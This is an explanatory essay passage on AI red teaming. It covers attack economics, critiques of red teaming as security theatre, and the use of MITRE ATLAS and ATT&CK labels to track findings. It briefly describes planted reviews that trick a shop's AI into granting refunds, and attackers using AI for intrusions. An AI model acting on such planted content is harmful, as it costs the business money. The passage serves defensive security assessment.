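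Their broader reply is that red teaming can't guarantee safety and shouldn't be expected to. No system is completely secure, so the practical aim is to make an attack cost more than it earns. Suppose planted reviews work once in 100 attempts and each costs a scammer 10p to post. A successful attack then costs £10 on average, which is worth paying for a £20 refund but not for a £5 one. The shop could make the attack unprofitable by lowering the refund limit, without making the model any harder to fool. An ATLAS label doesn't include the success rate or the cost per attempt, so it can't show whether an attack is profitable.

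Because repairs can create new risks, Bullwinkel and colleagues also suggest that "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders work together continually, may do more than a single exercise. They also look to regulation to enforce good security practice. They agree on the main point with the critics, who objected to treating red teaming as a cure for everything, not to red teaming itself.

Later work addresses other parts of the criticism. For example, CAISI's new attacks on agents overturned a reassuring result, whereas security theatre only reassures. The assessors embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI reduce the concern that developers evaluate their own work. But a company can still receive an accurate, independent report and launch the product anyway.

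A red-teaming exercise is theatre if no result would have changed anything, however many techniques it covered. A customer can check by asking what the supplier would have done after a bad result. The exercise could have changed the product if the supplier set a limit in advance, gave someone the power to delay the launch and repeated the attacks after each repair. The kettle shop could ask for one example of a finding that delayed a release.

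### What mapping is good for

A mapping can't prove that a product is safe, but it makes other work easier. Anthropic's study is some of the best evidence for this. Verizon included some of the results in its 2026 data breach report, and security staff who had never seen Anthropic's internal categories could look up the techniques in a catalogue they already used.

The labels also made changes over time much easier to see than written summaries would have. Between the first and second halves of the year, observations of phishing fell by 8.6%, while those of account discovery, which usually happens after a break-in, rose by 8.9%. These changes suggest that people were starting to use AI at later stages of their attacks.

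That comparison worked because Guru and colleagues used one version of ATT&CK throughout. Defense Evasion was the largest tactic in their data, appearing in 84% of accounts. MITRE split that tactic a month after the study period ended. If the researchers had switched versions halfway through, their largest category would have seemed to disappear. The kettle shop should relabel its old findings before comparing them with new ones, and keep the original labels so others can check the changes.

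Mapping can also expose gaps if testers explain them. A blank beside an ATLAS technique might mean that the technique doesn't apply, that the testers lacked access or that they ran out of time. The shop can ignore the first kind of blank, ask its model provider about the second and schedule tests for the third. If it tried 40 of the 101 techniques, ruled out 35 with reasons and left 26 untested, an insurer or a large customer would learn more from seeing those numbers than from a claim of "full ATLAS coverage".
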